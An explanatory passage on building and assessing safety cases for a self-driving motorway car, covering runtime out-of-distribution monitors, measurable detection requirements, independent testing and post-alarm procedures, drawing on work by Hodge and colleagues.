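A safety case is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers call the conditions it covers the operational design domain, which for the motorway car might be dry motorways in daylight. Hodge and colleagues explain that the safety case starts from hazards to the whole system and derives requirements for each learned component. It must be approved before deployment and maintained for as long as the system operates.

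A monitor can help engineers check whether the assumptions made during design still hold. For example, they can see from its logs if harmful mispredictions have become more frequent since a new road layout opened. The monitor can also form part of the argument that the system limits harm when the planner fails, if tests of the monitor and the fallback together support this.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that works correctly 99% of the time may still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. They also caution that "out of distribution" (OOD) does not mean "unsafe". They describe the cost-quantile test as flagging OOD trajectories, but a safety case should claim only that the observed cost was improbably high under the predicted distribution.

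An assessor should first ask for a measurable requirement. Hodge and colleagues suggest specifying a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate rather than "a robust OOD detector". For the motorway car, the requirement could be at most one false alarm per ten hours and, in 95% of harmful cut-ins, an alarm that leaves at least a second to brake. Demonstrating the first part at 95% confidence takes about 30 hours of normal driving without an alarm, and demonstrating the second takes 59 staged cut-ins without a late or missing alarm.

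The assessor should also ask who ran the tests. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers and for test data that the developers didn't use in training. The evidence should list the hazards that the cost function leaves out and name the safeguard that covers each one. It should also show which sensors and forecasts the planner, monitor and fallback share, since a fault in a shared sensor or forecast could disable all three.

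The safety case needs a plan for what happens after an alarm. Hodge and colleagues expect this plan to define the immediate action and how engineers will assess the alarm's impact and correct the problem. If the engineers retrain the planner, they have to recalibrate the monitor and repeat the acceptance tests before the car returns to the road.
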